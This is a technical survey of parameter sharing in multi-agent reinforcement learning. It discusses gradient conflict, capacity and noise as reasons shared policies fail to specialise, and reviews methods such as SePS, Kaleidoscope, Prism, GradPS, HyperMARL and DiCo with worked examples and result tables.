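$$\eta\,\Big(\|g_i\|^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} g_i \cdot g_j\Big)$$

The update harms agent $i$ only if the second term is negative and larger in magnitude than the first. A negative cosine between two agents' gradients therefore does not prove that either agent gets worse, and in a large team a third agent's gradient may cancel the conflict.

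*HPS*, a 2026 paper on shared networks, divides each gradient into a part that changes the length of a unit's weight vector and a part that changes its direction. Suppose the two parameters in the example are the weights into one unit, with current values (1, 0). The first component of each gradient then changes the vector's length, and the second changes its direction. The two agents' length components have opposite signs (1 and −0.8), but their direction components have the same sign (0.2 and 0.4). According to *HPS*, agents' gradients typically agree for the most part on direction but conflict substantially on length. Two agents' gradients can therefore have a strongly negative cosine even when both would turn the unit toward the same features.

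### Rewards for distinct and identical actions

Tessera and colleagues studied conflict in two games with $n$ agents and $n$ actions. In the distinct-action game, an agent receives $1/k$ if $k$ agents, itself included, chose its action. In the identical-action game, it receives $1/(n-k+1)$, which is 1 only if all agents agree. Each episode lasts ten steps, and at each step every agent observes all agents' actions from the previous step. The agents learned with REINFORCE. The table shows average rewards over ten seeds, and the last column shows the expected reward if agents chose uniformly at random.

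| Game | Agents | Separate networks | Full sharing | Full sharing with agent ID | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Distinct | 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Distinct | 8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Distinct | 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Identical | 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Identical | 4 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Identical | 8 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
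| Identical | 16 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.07 |

In the distinct-action game, agents that choose the same action split one point, so the average reward is the number of different actions divided by $n$. With 16 agents, a score of 0.13 means the team used about two different actions, so the ID barely separated the agents. Under full sharing without an ID, all the agents chose the same action.

Separate networks performed far better in the distinct-action game, but with 16 agents they did no better than chance in either game. Their agents chose about ten different actions because the networks differed, with no sign that they had learned to divide the actions between them. Learning is visible only in the small teams, whose scores of 0.88 and 0.74 exceed the chance levels of 0.75 and 0.68. Training lasted only 10,000 steps. Tessera and colleagues also kept the total number of parameters similar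 across methods, so each of the 16 separate networks had about 1,100, compared with 18,512 for the shared network with IDs.

Shared networks score below chance. In this game, training pushes a fully shared policy towards equal action probabilities, and agents that drew their actions independently from such a policy could score 0.64. Yet full sharing scored almost exactly $1/n$ in every team, with no variation between seeds. This is probably because the evaluation used each agent's most likely action, as in one of the tests by Amir and colleagues. If so, the scores with IDs show that most agents had the same most likely action, but their behaviour during training may have been more varied.

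IDs also made the identical-action game harder. The agents agree automatically without IDs, but adding IDs lets them differ, and training then has to remove the differences.

### Removing the observations

In the paper's most informative experiment, Tessera and colleagues trained a shared network on agent IDs alone, without the previous actions. In the distinct-action game, this network beat the one with both inputs at every team size. The agents' gradients were nearly orthogonal to one another, whereas with both inputs their cosine similarities were negative.

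With 16 agents, the network with only IDs had 2,128 parameters, about a ninth as many as the network that did worse. This is strong evidence that too little capacity does not explain the failure to specialise in this game.

The structure of the first layer shows why observations make the gradients overlap. As in the earlier formula, the layer computes $Wo + u_i + b$, where $u_i$ is the column of weights for agent $i$'s ID. Let $e_i$ be the gradient of agent $i$'s objective with respect to this sum. The gradients for $W$, $b$ and $u_i$ are then $e_i o^\top$, $e_i$ and $e_i$. All agents in the game have the same observation $o$, so two agents' gradients overlap in $W$ and $b$ but not in the ID columns. Their first-layer cosine is

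$$\cos(e_i, e_j) \times \frac{\|o\|^2 + 1}{\|o\|^2 + 2}$$

The reported network sizes imply that the observation has $n^2$ entries, as it would if it encoded each agent's last action as a one-hot vector. With 16 agents, it would then contain sixteen ones, so $\|o\|^2 = 16$ and the factor is $17/18$, or about 0.94. Without observations, the factor is $1/2$. Almost all of any disagreement between two agents therefore carries over to the first layer's gradients when the network receives observations, compared with half when it doesn't. The observation also makes the agents' hidden activations more alike, which increases the overlap in the next layer.

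Tessera and colleagues also ran a one-shot version of both games with up to 32 agents. IDs were enough for the shared network to stay close to the best possible reward in the distinct-action game and to reach it in the identical-action game. A single network can therefore learn to assign dozens of actions to dozens of agents, so the number of roles is not an obstacle in itself. However, this result does not independently support the first one, because a one-shot game has no previous actions to observe and its network therefore also receives only the ID.

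Leaving out observations does not lower the reward agents can earn in these games, because each agent can earn the full reward by always repeating its own action. A warehouse robot would be useless without observations, so it is important to understand why they did harm here. Conflict is only one possible explanation.

### Noise and weak IDs

Tessera and colleagues suggest that observation noise and agent identity become entangled in the shared weights. An agent may do well in one episode because of what its teammates happened to do, and the resulting update also changes weights that the other agents use. Their own method uses a second network to generate each agent's weights from its ID. In the dispersion task, its policy gradients varied less than those of parameter sharing with an ID. When they gave the second network the observation too, performance fell in both dispersion and a simulated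 humanoid with 17 agents.

The formula supporting this explanation splits each agent's gradient into two factors, one that depends only on the agent's ID and one that contains all the noise from its experience. But a network with a one-hot ID fits the same formula, because it also derives each agent's policy from the shared parameters in a fixed way, with only the first-layer offset differing between agents. We therefore can't tell from the formula alone which network has the noisier gradient, and the explanation depends on the measurements. Those don't isolate noise either, because a network that generates separate weights for each agent also changes how much the agents' gradients overlap.

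The ID may also have too little influence on the network. In the 16-agent game, sixteen entries of the observation are 1 at any time, but only one entry of the ID is. If all first-layer weights start with the same variance, the observation's contribution to each unit has four times the standard deviation of the ID's. The agents then start with very similar policies, unlike agents with separate networks.

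Loussouarn and colleagues tested a similar case with a single agent in a grid world. The goal and walls changed between ten phases, and the agent received a label for the current phase, much as a shared policy receives an agent ID. They added up to 128 noise inputs. The table gives the average reward per step.

| Noise inputs | One policy with phase label | Shared layers, separate outputs | Separate policies |
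|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.142 | 0.098 | 0.121 |
| 32 | 0.136 | 0.120 | 0.084 |
| 128 | 0.063 | 0.097 | 0.054 |

The single policy lost more than half of its reward with 128 noise inputs, and Loussouarn and colleagues suggest that it made too little use of the phase label. But the separate policies, which had no label, lost about the same proportion, so the noise seems to have made the task harder in general. The network with separate outputs lost much less, which could mean that letting a label select part of the network directly helps, but this was one experiment with three seeds.

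### Units that serve only some agents

Conflict might also be concentrated in certain units of the network. *GradPS* (Qin, Liu et al., 2025) describes "futile neurons", units whose updates cancel out because the agents' gradients conflict. In the two-parameter example, the agents' gradients for the first weight are 1 and −0.8, so the sum is only 0.2 although each gradient is large. A unit with many such weights barely learns. The paper finds that these units lead to slow learning and similar policies, so it copies each one and assigns the copies to groups of agents whose gradients agree. The copies add parameters as well as reducing conflict, so an improvement alone would not show which of the two mattered.

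Low gradients and low activations are different problems. *Dormant* units have outputs close to zero, so they contribute little to the network's decisions. *PRIME* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2026) studied them in a simulation where three drones provide emergency communication after a disaster. MAPPO trained one shared policy with two layers of 32 units while the users' needs changed from phase to phase. In the first policy layer, about 45% of the units were dormant but only about 17% had negligible gradients, which means many dormant units were still learning.

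Whether a unit was dormant also depended on which drone's observations the network was processing. In the policy layers, between 5% and 18% of units were dormant for some drones and active for others, which is about two to six units in a layer of 32. This need not be a fault, since a network that produces different roles may need some units to be active for one agent and dormant for another. But the low percentages could equally mean that the drones used the network in nearly the same way. Qiu and colleagues did not test whether the drones needed different roles, so their results do not show which explanation is correct.

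The choice of which units to reset mattered. Resetting only those with both low activations and low gradients raised the return by 24.9% over ordinary MAPPO. This gain concerns a team's ability to keep learning when its task changes, which is separate from its ability to divide up roles.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stagnant Neuron*, call a unit stagnant if the ratio of its gradient to its weights is less than a quarter of the average for its layer. When they altered the gradients to make more units stagnant, the error in a small matrix game grew, so such units can slow learning. But they mainly studied methods such as QMIX, and most of the stagnant units were in the network that combines the agents' values into a team value. That network does not choose actions, so the finding is only indirect evidence about shared actors.

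*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (2026)* locates the problem in the whole representation instead of particular units. In its experiments, agents shared one value function and one store of experience. As the agents explored more, the network received increasingly incompatible signals and lost the features that distinguished their situations. The paper attributes the collapse to interference within a fixed capacity, not to failed optimisation. If capacity were the main limit, larger networks should help, but they did not in blind-particle spread. That comparison is loose, because a value function that learns from stored experience may fail differently from an actor that learns from current data.

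### A cross-check with one agent and many phases

In the tasks of Loussouarn and colleagues, a single policy has to behave differently in different phases, but no other agents are learning. There is therefore no moving target and no credit to divide among teammates. If sharing parameters still causes trouble in these tasks, neither problem can be the whole explanation.

The main task is to position two high-altitude communication platforms over the areas with the most users. These areas change from phase to phase, and one policy controls both platforms. With 20 phases of 500 steps each, using a separate policy for each phase worked much better than using a single policy that received the phase and the time within it. Giving the single policy more capacity did not close the gap.

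| Policy | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| One policy, standard size | 27.1 |
| One policy, double width | 24.3 |
| One policy, four hidden layers | 29.5 |
| One policy, six hidden layers | 29.0 |
| One policy, eight hidden layers | 23.3 |
| Separate policy for each phase | 42.3 |

The very deep networks were also unstable in training, so their results are weak evidence about capacity. The 20 separate policies still had more parameters in total than the enlarged single networks. Even so, if the standard network were too small, doubling its width should have raised the reward at least a little, but the reward fell.

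Loussouarn and colleagues also measured the gradients for each phase. In the single policy, the average cosine between pairs of gradients was close to zero. Between 46% and 60% of the pairs had negative cosines, but the combined update opposed the gradients of at most 2% of the phases. The researchers therefore reject destructive interference as the main cause. Two methods that adjust gradients to reduce conflict raised the reward only from 25.5 to 28.9 and 28.1, while separate policies reached 43.3 with the same amount of training.

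Their alternative is *gradient dilution*. If $M$ phases have orthogonal gradients of equal length, the cosine between each phase's gradient and the average gradient is $1/\sqrt{M}$. For 20 phases this is 0.22, close to the measured 0.195. If the length of each step is fixed, each phase gains only about a fifth of what it would gain from a step of its own. Dilution depends on a limit on step length, because with a plain sum of orthogonal gradients and an unchanged learning rate, each phase would gain as much as it would alone. In practice, clipping and caps on the gradient's length restrict how far a shared policy can move.

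Dilution explains slow learning better than it explains a low final result, because more training steps should make up for smaller gains per step. With four times as much training, the single policy's reward rose only from 26.2 to 30.1, and it was slightly higher at the halfway point than at the end.

The gradient measurements could also miss a conflict, because random noise makes conflicting gradients look orthogonal. If the squared length of the noise in each estimate is nine times that of the true gradient, a true cosine of −0.79 appears as about −0.08. Once a shared policy has stopped improving, the exact gradients of its phases should roughly cancel, so gradients that look orthogonal at that point may be mostly noise. The measurements also come from particular checkpoints, so they could miss a conflict early in training that determined which solution the network reached.

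*Phase-Aware Mixture of Experts for Agentic Reinforcement Learning (2026)* reports strong conflict in a similar setting, where a language-model agent used one policy for several phases, such as exploring and handling objects. The conflict score averages the size of the negative cosines between the phases' gradients, counting positive cosines as zero. For the single policy, the score stayed between 0.4 and 0.8 for much of training and settled around 0.45. When different phases used different parts of the network, it was close to zero by epoch 50. That drop follows almost automatically from separating the parameters, so it doesn't prove that conflict had been holding back performance. But the single policy's high score shows that gradients are not always nearly orthogonal, as they were in the platform task.

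The harm from sharing also depends on how much the phases differ. In a simulated pendulum task with ten phases, Loussouarn and colleagues varied the distance between the target angles. With identical targets, one shared policy scored −1.37 and separate policies scored −6.01, because each separate policy had too little data. With the targets as far apart as possible, separate policies did slightly better, scoring −1.60 against −1.69 for the shared policy.

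### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Too little capacity is the weakest explanation so far. Larger shared networks failed in blind-particle spread, dispersion and the platform task, and a much smaller network did better in the distinct-action game. Results from the games directly support conflict as an explanation, but measurements in the platform task suggest that it is not always the main cause. No experiment has yet separated conflict from noise or from a weak ID, because removing the observations changes all three at once.

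The repeated distinct-action game is small enough for changes that affect them more selectively.

| Change to training | Likely cause if agents with IDs then specialise |
|---|---|
| much larger batches | noise in the gradient estimates |
| a constant vector of the same length instead of the observation | variation in the observations |
| an ID input four times as large | an ID that is too weak beside the observation |
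| removal of the opposing parts of agents' gradients | gradient conflict |
| copies of futile units, compared with copies of random units | conflict concentrated in a few units |

The constant vector carries no noise but leaves the first-layer overlap at 0.94, so if agents with IDs still failed, noisy observations could not be the reason. Enlarging the ID is a less clean test because it would strengthen the ID and reduce conflict at the same time. With 16 agents, the larger ID would match the length of the observation, but it would also cut the overlap from 0.94 to about 0.52.

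To find out whether shared updates harm any agent in harder tasks, which pairwise cosines cannot show, researchers could measure each agent's gain from the combined update, $g_i \cdot \sum_j g_j$. They would measure it from the start of training, using batches large enough to keep the noise small.

To test capacity, one could train separate networks until they solve the task, then train a single network with IDs to imitate them. If the imitation succeeds, the network is large enough. Loussouarn and colleagues tried this in the platform task, and the single network scored only 13.0, compared with 46.7 for the separate policies it imitated. A larger network with more training reached 27.7. This is the best evidence that a shared network of ordinary size may be too small to represent all the behaviours well, but a low score has other possible causes. Small imitation errors can lead to situations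 that the original policies never visited, and imitation also trains all phases through the same weights. Measuring how closely the single network matches the original policies in the situations it reaches itself would help distinguish these causes.

If the imitation succeeded, reinforcement learning could continue from the network trained by imitation. If the agents then kept their roles, the difficulty would be in finding those roles from a random start. If the roles faded, the shared updates would be destroying solutions that the network can represent.

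## Methods that share some parameters and keep agents different

When agents share a network and receive one-hot IDs, each agent's only separate weights are the few connecting its ID to the first layer. To let agents differ in more of the network while still learning from pooled data, researchers have grouped similar agents, switched off or copied parts of a shared network, and generated each agent's weights from its ID. Others have changed the training objective to reward or enforce differences between agents.

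### One network for each group of agents

*Selective parameter sharing* (SePS), which Christianos and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains one network for each group of similar agents. It finds the groups before reinforcement learning begins. All agents first act at random while the program stores their observations, actions and rewards. The program then trains two networks on these data:

- The encoder receives only an agent's number $i$ and outputs a probability distribution over codes $z$, which are vectors of five numbers.
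- The decoder receives a code drawn from this distribution, together with the agent's observation and action, and predicts the reward and the next observation.

The encoder never receives the observation or the action, so a code can improve the predictions only by carrying information about the agent itself. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid i)}\big[\log p(r_t \mid o_{t+1}, a_t, o_t, z) + \log p(o_{t+1} \mid a_t, o_t, z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid i)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

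The first two terms reward accurate predictions. The last term pulls all codes towards the same fixed distribution $p(z)$, so codes differ only where differing improves the predictions. Christianos and colleagues gave this last term a small weight, $\beta = 10^{-4}$.

In blind-particle spread, for example, suppose a red agent and a blue agent both stand on the red landmark and receive rewards of 0 and −1. If their codes are identical, the decoder's best prediction is −0.5 for both. Different codes let it predict both rewards correctly, so training moves the codes apart, even though no agent can observe its own colour. K-means clustering then sorts the agents' average codes into $K$ groups, and each group trains its own actor-critic networks.

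The table compares SePS with the best of the three usual arrangements on each task. Higher returns are better.

| Task | SePS | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured warehouse, 4 robots | 7.03 ± 3.72 | 2.93 ± 2.25 (separate) |
| Coloured warehouse, 8 robots | 20.88 ± 1.15 | 10.35 ± 8.65 (shared with ID) |
| Coloured warehouse, 16 robots | 32.27 ± 3.16 | 21.30 ± 15.13 (shared with ID) |
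| Blind-particle spread, 30 agents, 5 colours, different observations | −374 ± 39 | −398 ± 24 (separate) |
| Blind-particle spread, 200 agents, 4 colours, different observations | −2,523 ± 276 | −4,086 ± 4 (shared with ID) |
| StarCraft MMM2 | 179 ± 7 | 168 ± 30 (shared with ID) |

With eight robots in the coloured warehouse, SePS doubled the return and cut its standard deviation from 8.65 to 1.15. Each network learned from four robots of one colour, which gave it enough experience to learn despite the rare rewards, and it never had to control robots of the other colour. On MMM2 and in blind-particle spread with 30 agents, the gains were within the variation between runs.

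The groups matched the true agent types in every environment and with every random seed. The coloured warehouse may have been an easy test, because robots of different colours also had different actions. The encoder could therefore distinguish them even before any randomly moving robot made a delivery.

Choosing too few groups does more harm than choosing too many. In a warehouse with nine robots of three colours, extra groups made little difference, but returns fell with fewer than three. This makes sense because splitting a group only reduces the data for each network, whereas merging two colours forces robots that need different behaviour to share a policy. With one group, SePS is the same as full sharing. Christianos and colleagues also tested the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the spread within groups to the distance between them, and it reliably picked the number an expert would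 have chosen.

The method needs orders of magnitude less random data than the amount of data used for reinforcement learning. But it can only separate agents that differ in their rewards or in how the environment responds to them. Christianos and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot separate identical agents that need different roles. In the XOR game, nothing would make the two agents' codes differ, so SePS would put both agents in one group, and a shared policy without IDs earns at most 0.5. SePS also misses differences that appear only later in an episode. Christianos and colleagues suggest repeating the grouping with partly trained policies. That could help when agents' tasks diverge over time, but identical agents in one group would first have to behave differently while sharing a network.

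*Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that changes parameter sharing during training. It measures several types of difference between agents and uses them to decide which agents share parameters. The researchers report that it adapts better than other sharing methods.

### Switching off different weights for each agent

A mask lets agents use different parts of one network. In the simplest version, the program removes a random set of units for each agent before training and never changes the choice. Li, Pan and Zhang (2024), in *Kaleidoscope*, instead learn which individual weights to remove. Agent $i$'s parameters are

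$$\theta_i = \theta_0 \odot M_i, \qquad m_i^{(k)} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |\theta_0^{(k)}| > \sigma(s_i^{(k)}) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\theta_0$ is the common set of parameters, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\sigma(s_i^{(k)})$ is a learned threshold between 0 and 1. If a common weight is 0.4, an agent with a threshold of 0.3 keeps it and an agent with a threshold of 0.5 sets it to zero.

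A weight that an agent has switched off receives no gradient from that agent's experience. Masks can therefore prevent conflicting updates, but only where agents have switched off different weights. They also cannot give two agents opposite values of the same weight, so if one agent needs 0.4 and the other −0.4, the network has to use a different weight for each.

Nothing so far stops the masks from becoming identical, so Li and colleagues add a term to the objective that rewards differences between them:

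$$J^{\text{div}} = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} \big\| \theta_0 \odot (M_i - M_j) \big\|_1$$

The weight of 0.4 in the example adds 0.4 to the term for each ordering of the two agents, or 0.8 in total. The term counts large weights more heavily because removing them changes the output more. Masks also tend to remove more weights over time, so the program periodically gives new random values to some of the weights that every agent's mask removes.

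Li and colleagues tested Kaleidoscope in eleven scenarios, using the value-based method QMIX for discrete actions and MATD3, an actor-critic method with centralised critics, for continuous ones. Kaleidoscope did better overall than separate networks, full sharing with or without IDs, SePS, separate output heads and fixed random pruning. Removing the diversity term hurt performance most, because the masks then only made each agent's network smaller. Fixed masks, and masks on whole units instead of single weights, also did worse. In multi-agent MuJoCo, part of Kaleidoscope's advantage came from also using masks to get several different value estimates from one critic network.

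In SMACv2, where unit types vary, agents of the same type shared a mask instead of each having their own. These agents are like a group in SePS, except that all groups still share the underlying weights.

Masked weights in Kaleidoscope are zero, so a trained agent needs only 68% to 90% of the calculations required by full sharing with an ID. This shortens running time only if the software skips the zeros. Kaleidoscope pools data across agents, but it does not save memory during training. Each agent needs its own threshold for every weight, so a team of eight stores nine numbers per weight (the shared weight and eight thresholds), one more than with eight separate networks.

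### Masks on singular values

*Prism* reduces this cost by giving each agent a mask on a much shorter list of numbers. It writes each weight matrix as a singular value decomposition,

$$W = U\, \text{diag}(s)\, V^\top = \sum_j s_j\, u_j v_j^\top$$

Each term in the sum detects one pattern $v_j$ in the layer's input and turns it into one pattern $u_j$ in the output, with strength $s_j$. All agents share the patterns and some of the strengths. The remaining strengths are separate for each agent, and the user chooses what proportion of the strengths to share.

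For the part that can differ, agent $i$ multiplies the strengths by the mask

$$m_i = \text{ReLU}\big(s / \max(s) - \sigma(t_i)\big)$$

where $t_i$ is learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the strengths are 2 and 1, which become 1 and 0.5 after division by the largest. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.6, agent 1's mask is 0.7 and 0, so its strengths are 1.4 and 0. With thresholds of 0.8 and 0.1, agent 2's mask is 0.2 and 0.4, so both of its strengths are 0.4. Agent 1 ignores the second pattern, while agent 2 uses both equally. A diversity term like Kaleidoscope's keeps the masks different, and another term keeps the patterns close to orthogonal so that changing one strength does not interfere with the others.

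For a square layer with $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs, $n$ agents need $(n+1)d^2$ numbers with masks on weights, but at most $2d^2 + d + nd$ with masks on singular values. The table lists these totals for $d = 64$, excluding biases. Full sharing needs 4,096 for any number of agents.

| Agents | Separate networks | Masks on weights | Masks on singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,192 | 12,288 | 8,384 |
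| 8 | 32,768 | 36,864 | 8,768 |
| 128 | 524,288 | 528,384 | 16,448 |

With two agents, the decomposition saves no parameters compared with separate networks, because it needs two matrices where an ordinary layer has one. The saving is very large for a large team.

In experiments on foraging, SMACv2 and multi-agent MuJoCo, Prism matched or beat the other sharing methods in most tasks. It also stayed competitive when all methods had the same number of parameters, and when they had half as many as separate networks. Writing the shared network in decomposed form, with IDs but no masks, improved results in a four-agent simulated ant, so only part of the gain there came from the masks. Removing the diversity term greatly reduced performance, especially in MuJoCo.

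Prism's main restriction is that agents can only rescale the common patterns, so the shared matrices must learn even a pattern that only one agent needs. The best proportion of strengths to share also depends on the task. Sharing half of them sped up learning in a SMACv2 battle, but the proportion hardly mattered in the ant task. All of Prism's experiments used learning from stored experience, so they do not show how well it works with IPPO or MAPPO.

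### Copying the units where agents conflict

Masks let agents differ throughout the network, whether or not they need to. GradPS lets them differ only at the futile neurons described earlier, where their gradients cancel out. Each group of agents with compatible gradients gets its own copy of such a neuron, and the group's members pool their data to train it.

In the earlier two-parameter example, the agents' gradients for the first weight added up to only 0.2. If each agent has its own copy of that weight, one copy has a gradient of 1 and the other −0.8. In a layer with 128 inputs, each copy of a unit adds 128 incoming weights and a bias, which is a small increase if only a few units are copied.

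Qin and colleagues report that GradPS learned diverse policies and performed well. It can respond to conflicts that appear during training, including those between identical agents, which SePS cannot do. However, Tessera and colleagues point out that the user has to choose a conflict threshold and the number of groups. Noise in the gradient estimates can also hide a real conflict or cause agents to be grouped wrongly. If conflict is spread over the whole network, copying the affected units requires almost as many parameters as separate networks.

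### Generating each agent's weights

HyperMARL uses a shared network, called a *hypernetwork*, to generate a complete set of weights for each agent. The hypernetwork takes a vector $e^i$ that represents agent $i$ and outputs the parameters of that agent's actor, $\theta^i = h_\psi(e^i)$. A second hypernetwork can do the same for the critics. Training updates only the hypernetworks' own parameters and, in one version, the vectors $e^i$.

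In the linear version, $e^i$ is a one-hot ID, so the hypernetwork adds a shared weight vector $b$ to a vector $w_i$ specific to agent $i$. Without $b$, this would be the same as giving each agent a separate network. In the nonlinear version, $e^i$ is a short learned vector, or embedding, which passes through at least one hidden layer. All agents then share the whole hypernetwork, and similar embeddings produce similar policies.

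#### The factored gradient

By the chain rule, the gradient for the hypernetwork is

$$\nabla_\psi J = \sum_i \underbrace{\nabla_\psi h_\psi(e^i)}_{\text{depends on identity}} \; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[A\, \nabla_{\theta^i} \log \pi(a^i \mid h^i; \theta^i)\big]}_{\text{depends on experience}}$$

where $A$ is the advantage. The second factor is agent $i$'s ordinary policy gradient, as it would be with a separate network. The first translates this gradient into changes to the hypernetwork.

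During one update, the first factor is fixed because it contains only the agent's embedding and the current parameters. All the noise from observations, actions and rewards is in the second factor, which the program averages over agent $i$'s own data, so Tessera and colleagues expect less noise to become entangled with identity. But a network with a one-hot ID fits the same formula, so their argument depends on the lower gradient variance they measured.

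The linear version shows more clearly how the generator reduces conflict. Agent $i$'s gradient $g_i$ changes both $w_i$ and $b$, while other agents' gradients change only $b$. With learning rate $\eta$, agent $i$'s weights therefore move by

$$\eta\Big(2g_i + \sum_{j \neq i} g_j\Big)$$

In the earlier example with conflicting gradients (1, 0.2) and (−0.8, 0.4), the agents gained 0.32 and 0.08 from a fully shared update. With this update they gain 1.36 and 0.88. Part of the increase comes from longer steps, but even with half the learning rate the gains are 0.68 and 0.44. Each agent still learns from the others through $b$, but its own gradient counts twice as much as each of theirs.

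#### Results over 22 scenarios

Tessera and colleagues tested HyperMARL in 22 scenarios from five environments, with 2 to 30 agents. They compared it with six other methods, but ran most of those methods only on the tasks they were designed for.

In dispersion, HyperMARL matched the performance of separate networks, while parameter sharing with agent IDs did not. In multi-agent MuJoCo, it scored highest in three of four tasks and was the only shared-actor method that learned stably in the 17-agent humanoid task. In navigation, it matched or beat the other methods whether agents' goals were the same, different or mixed, and its lead was clearest with eight agents. In StarCraft-style battles, where similar behaviour works well, it did about as well as full sharing.

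They also compared HyperMARL with Kaleidoscope, using Kaleidoscope's original MATD3 code. The table gives average returns.

| MuJoCo task | Separate actors | Kaleidoscope | HyperMARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,270 | 6,161 | 5,887 |
| Half-cheetah | 6,777 | 6,901 | 7,057 |
| Walker | 5,772 | 6,664 | 7,058 |
| Swimmer with ten agents | 454 | 462 | 466 |

HyperMARL's confidence intervals overlap with Kaleidoscope's in all four tasks, so it is unclear which method performs better. HyperMARL used two critics and no diversity term, whereas Kaleidoscope used five critics. In four versions of blind-particle spread, HyperMARL scored 4 to 22 points higher than SePS, but the intervals overlap there too. HyperMARL also did not need to group agents beforehand.

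The embeddings adapted to the task. They started at right angles to one another, with an average cosine distance of 1. After training in four-agent navigation, the distance was 0.88 when all agents had the same goal and 1.01 when their goals differed.

#### Joining identity and observation again

The drop in performance when the hypernetwork also receives the observation, mentioned earlier, fits this explanation, because the first factor of the gradient then varies with each observation. Noise may not be the only reason, though, since the hypernetwork also has the harder task of producing new weights for every observation.

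A second test removed the scaling that gives the generated weights the same initial spread as the weights of an ordinary network. This made little difference on the dispersion task but hurt performance on the humanoid task.

#### What the hypernetwork costs

The hypernetwork's last layer has an output for every weight in an agent's policy. If the policy has 5,000 parameters and the hypernetwork's last hidden layer has 64 units, the output layer alone has $64 \times 5{,}000 + 5{,}000 = 325{,}000$ parameters, as many as 65 separate policies. Each additional agent adds only an embedding, which was four numbers in dispersion with IPPO. The nonlinear version therefore has more parameters than separate networks for small teams and fewer for very large ones, while the linear version grows with the team just as separate networks do. After training, each agent can keep its generated weights, and the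 hypernetwork is no longer needed.

HyperMARL's performance can depend heavily on its settings. In a battle with 20 agents, the best version used embeddings of four numbers and one hidden layer of 16 units, and won 45% of the time, compared with 42% for full sharing. With embeddings of 64 numbers and two hidden layers of 64 units, at the same learning rate, HyperMARL won only 9%. Tessera and colleagues suggest that small embeddings make it easier for agents to learn similar behaviour, which suits this task.

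### Rewarding agents for being recognisable

Instead of changing the network, a designer can pay agents to behave differently. Chenghao Li, Tonghan Wang and colleagues did this in *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021). According to Tessera and colleagues, the method maximises the *mutual information* between agents' IDs and their trajectories, meaning what they observe and do over an episode:

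$$I(\text{id}; \tau) = H(\text{id}) - H(\text{id} \mid \tau)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about which agent produced a trajectory before seeing the trajectory, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With four equally likely agents, the mutual information is 0 if they all behave alike and $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ if you can always tell the agent from its trajectory.

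In principle, such a reward can separate identical agents even before they receive any reward from the task. But the bonus also encourages differences that serve no purpose. A warehouse robot could make itself recognisable by always turning left before it moves, which does not help it make deliveries. When the task requires identical behaviour, the bonus works against it. In the two-agent identical-action game, each agent receives 1 if their actions match and 0.5 if they differ. If the bonus is $\beta$ times the mutual information, agents that always differ receive $0.5 + 0.69\beta$, which is more than the 1 they would receive for solving the task when $\beta$ is above about 0.72.

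The user therefore has to choose the size of the bonus and usually needs another network to estimate how recognisable the agents are. Tessera and colleagues left this method out of their experiments because it had done worse in earlier tests than ordinary full sharing and separate networks.

### Measuring and fixing the amount of difference

*System neural diversity* (SND) measures how different a team's policies are. For $n$ agents and a set of observations $\mathcal{O}$, it is the average distance between two agents' action probabilities when both receive the same observation:

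$$\text{SND} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)\,|\mathcal{O}|} \sum_{i < j} \sum_{o \in \mathcal{O}} D\big(\pi^i(o), \pi^j(o)\big)$$

The original version of SND uses the Wasserstein distance, which for two normal distributions with the same spread is the distance between their means. Tessera and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which also suits discrete actions. It ranges from 0 for policies with identical action probabilities to 1 for policies that never choose the same action. If two of three agents always act alike and the third never acts like them, the three pairs have distances of 0, 1 and 1, so SND is about 0.67.

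SND measures how much policies differ, not how differently the agents actually behave. Two robots that share one network and have no IDs have an SND of 0, even if they are doing different jobs at opposite ends of the warehouse. Untrained separate networks can have a high SND because their random weights differ. SND also depends on which observations are used to compute it. Tessera and colleagues used a million observations, drawn from episodes of both separate and shared policies.

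*Diversity control* (DiCo), a method by Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), holds SND at a target that the user sets. Büchi, Flageat and colleagues (2026), in *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it builds each agent's output from two parts:

$$f(o) + \lambda\, d_i(o)$$

All agents share the function $f$, while $d_i$ is agent $i$'s own deviation. The factor $\lambda$ scales the deviations until SND matches the target. Suppose two agents steer with deviations of 0.1 and −0.1, a distance of 0.2, and the target is 1.2. Then $\lambda$ is 6 and the deviations become 0.6 and −0.6. If training shrinks the original deviations to 0.01 and −0.01, $\lambda$ rises to 60 and the distance stays at 1.2. This prevents agents from drifting into the same behaviour without adding a bonus that could conflict with the task reward. Each agent needs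 an additional deviation network.

### Why more diversity is not always better

The difficulty with DiCo is choosing the target diversity. If all agents should do the same thing, any target above zero forces some of them to do something worse. Amir and colleagues showed that many reward functions give no advantage to different behaviour, as when a task's score is the average of the agents' efforts and the team's reward is the average of the task scores.

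Even when differences between agents help, a team may need only a few roles. Suppose eight agents must cover two goals, each goal's score is the highest effort any agent puts into it, and the team reward is the lower of the two scores. By the formula of Amir and colleagues, the gain from different behaviour is 0.5, whether there are two agents or eight. Assigning four agents to each goal achieves this gain. If agents with different goals never choose the same action and agents with the same goal act identically, 16 of the 28 pairs differ and SND is about 0.57 on the Jensen–Shannon scale. Raising SND to 1 would require agents with the same goal to act differently too, without increasing the reward. With more roles, each role also has fewer agents whose experience can be pooled.

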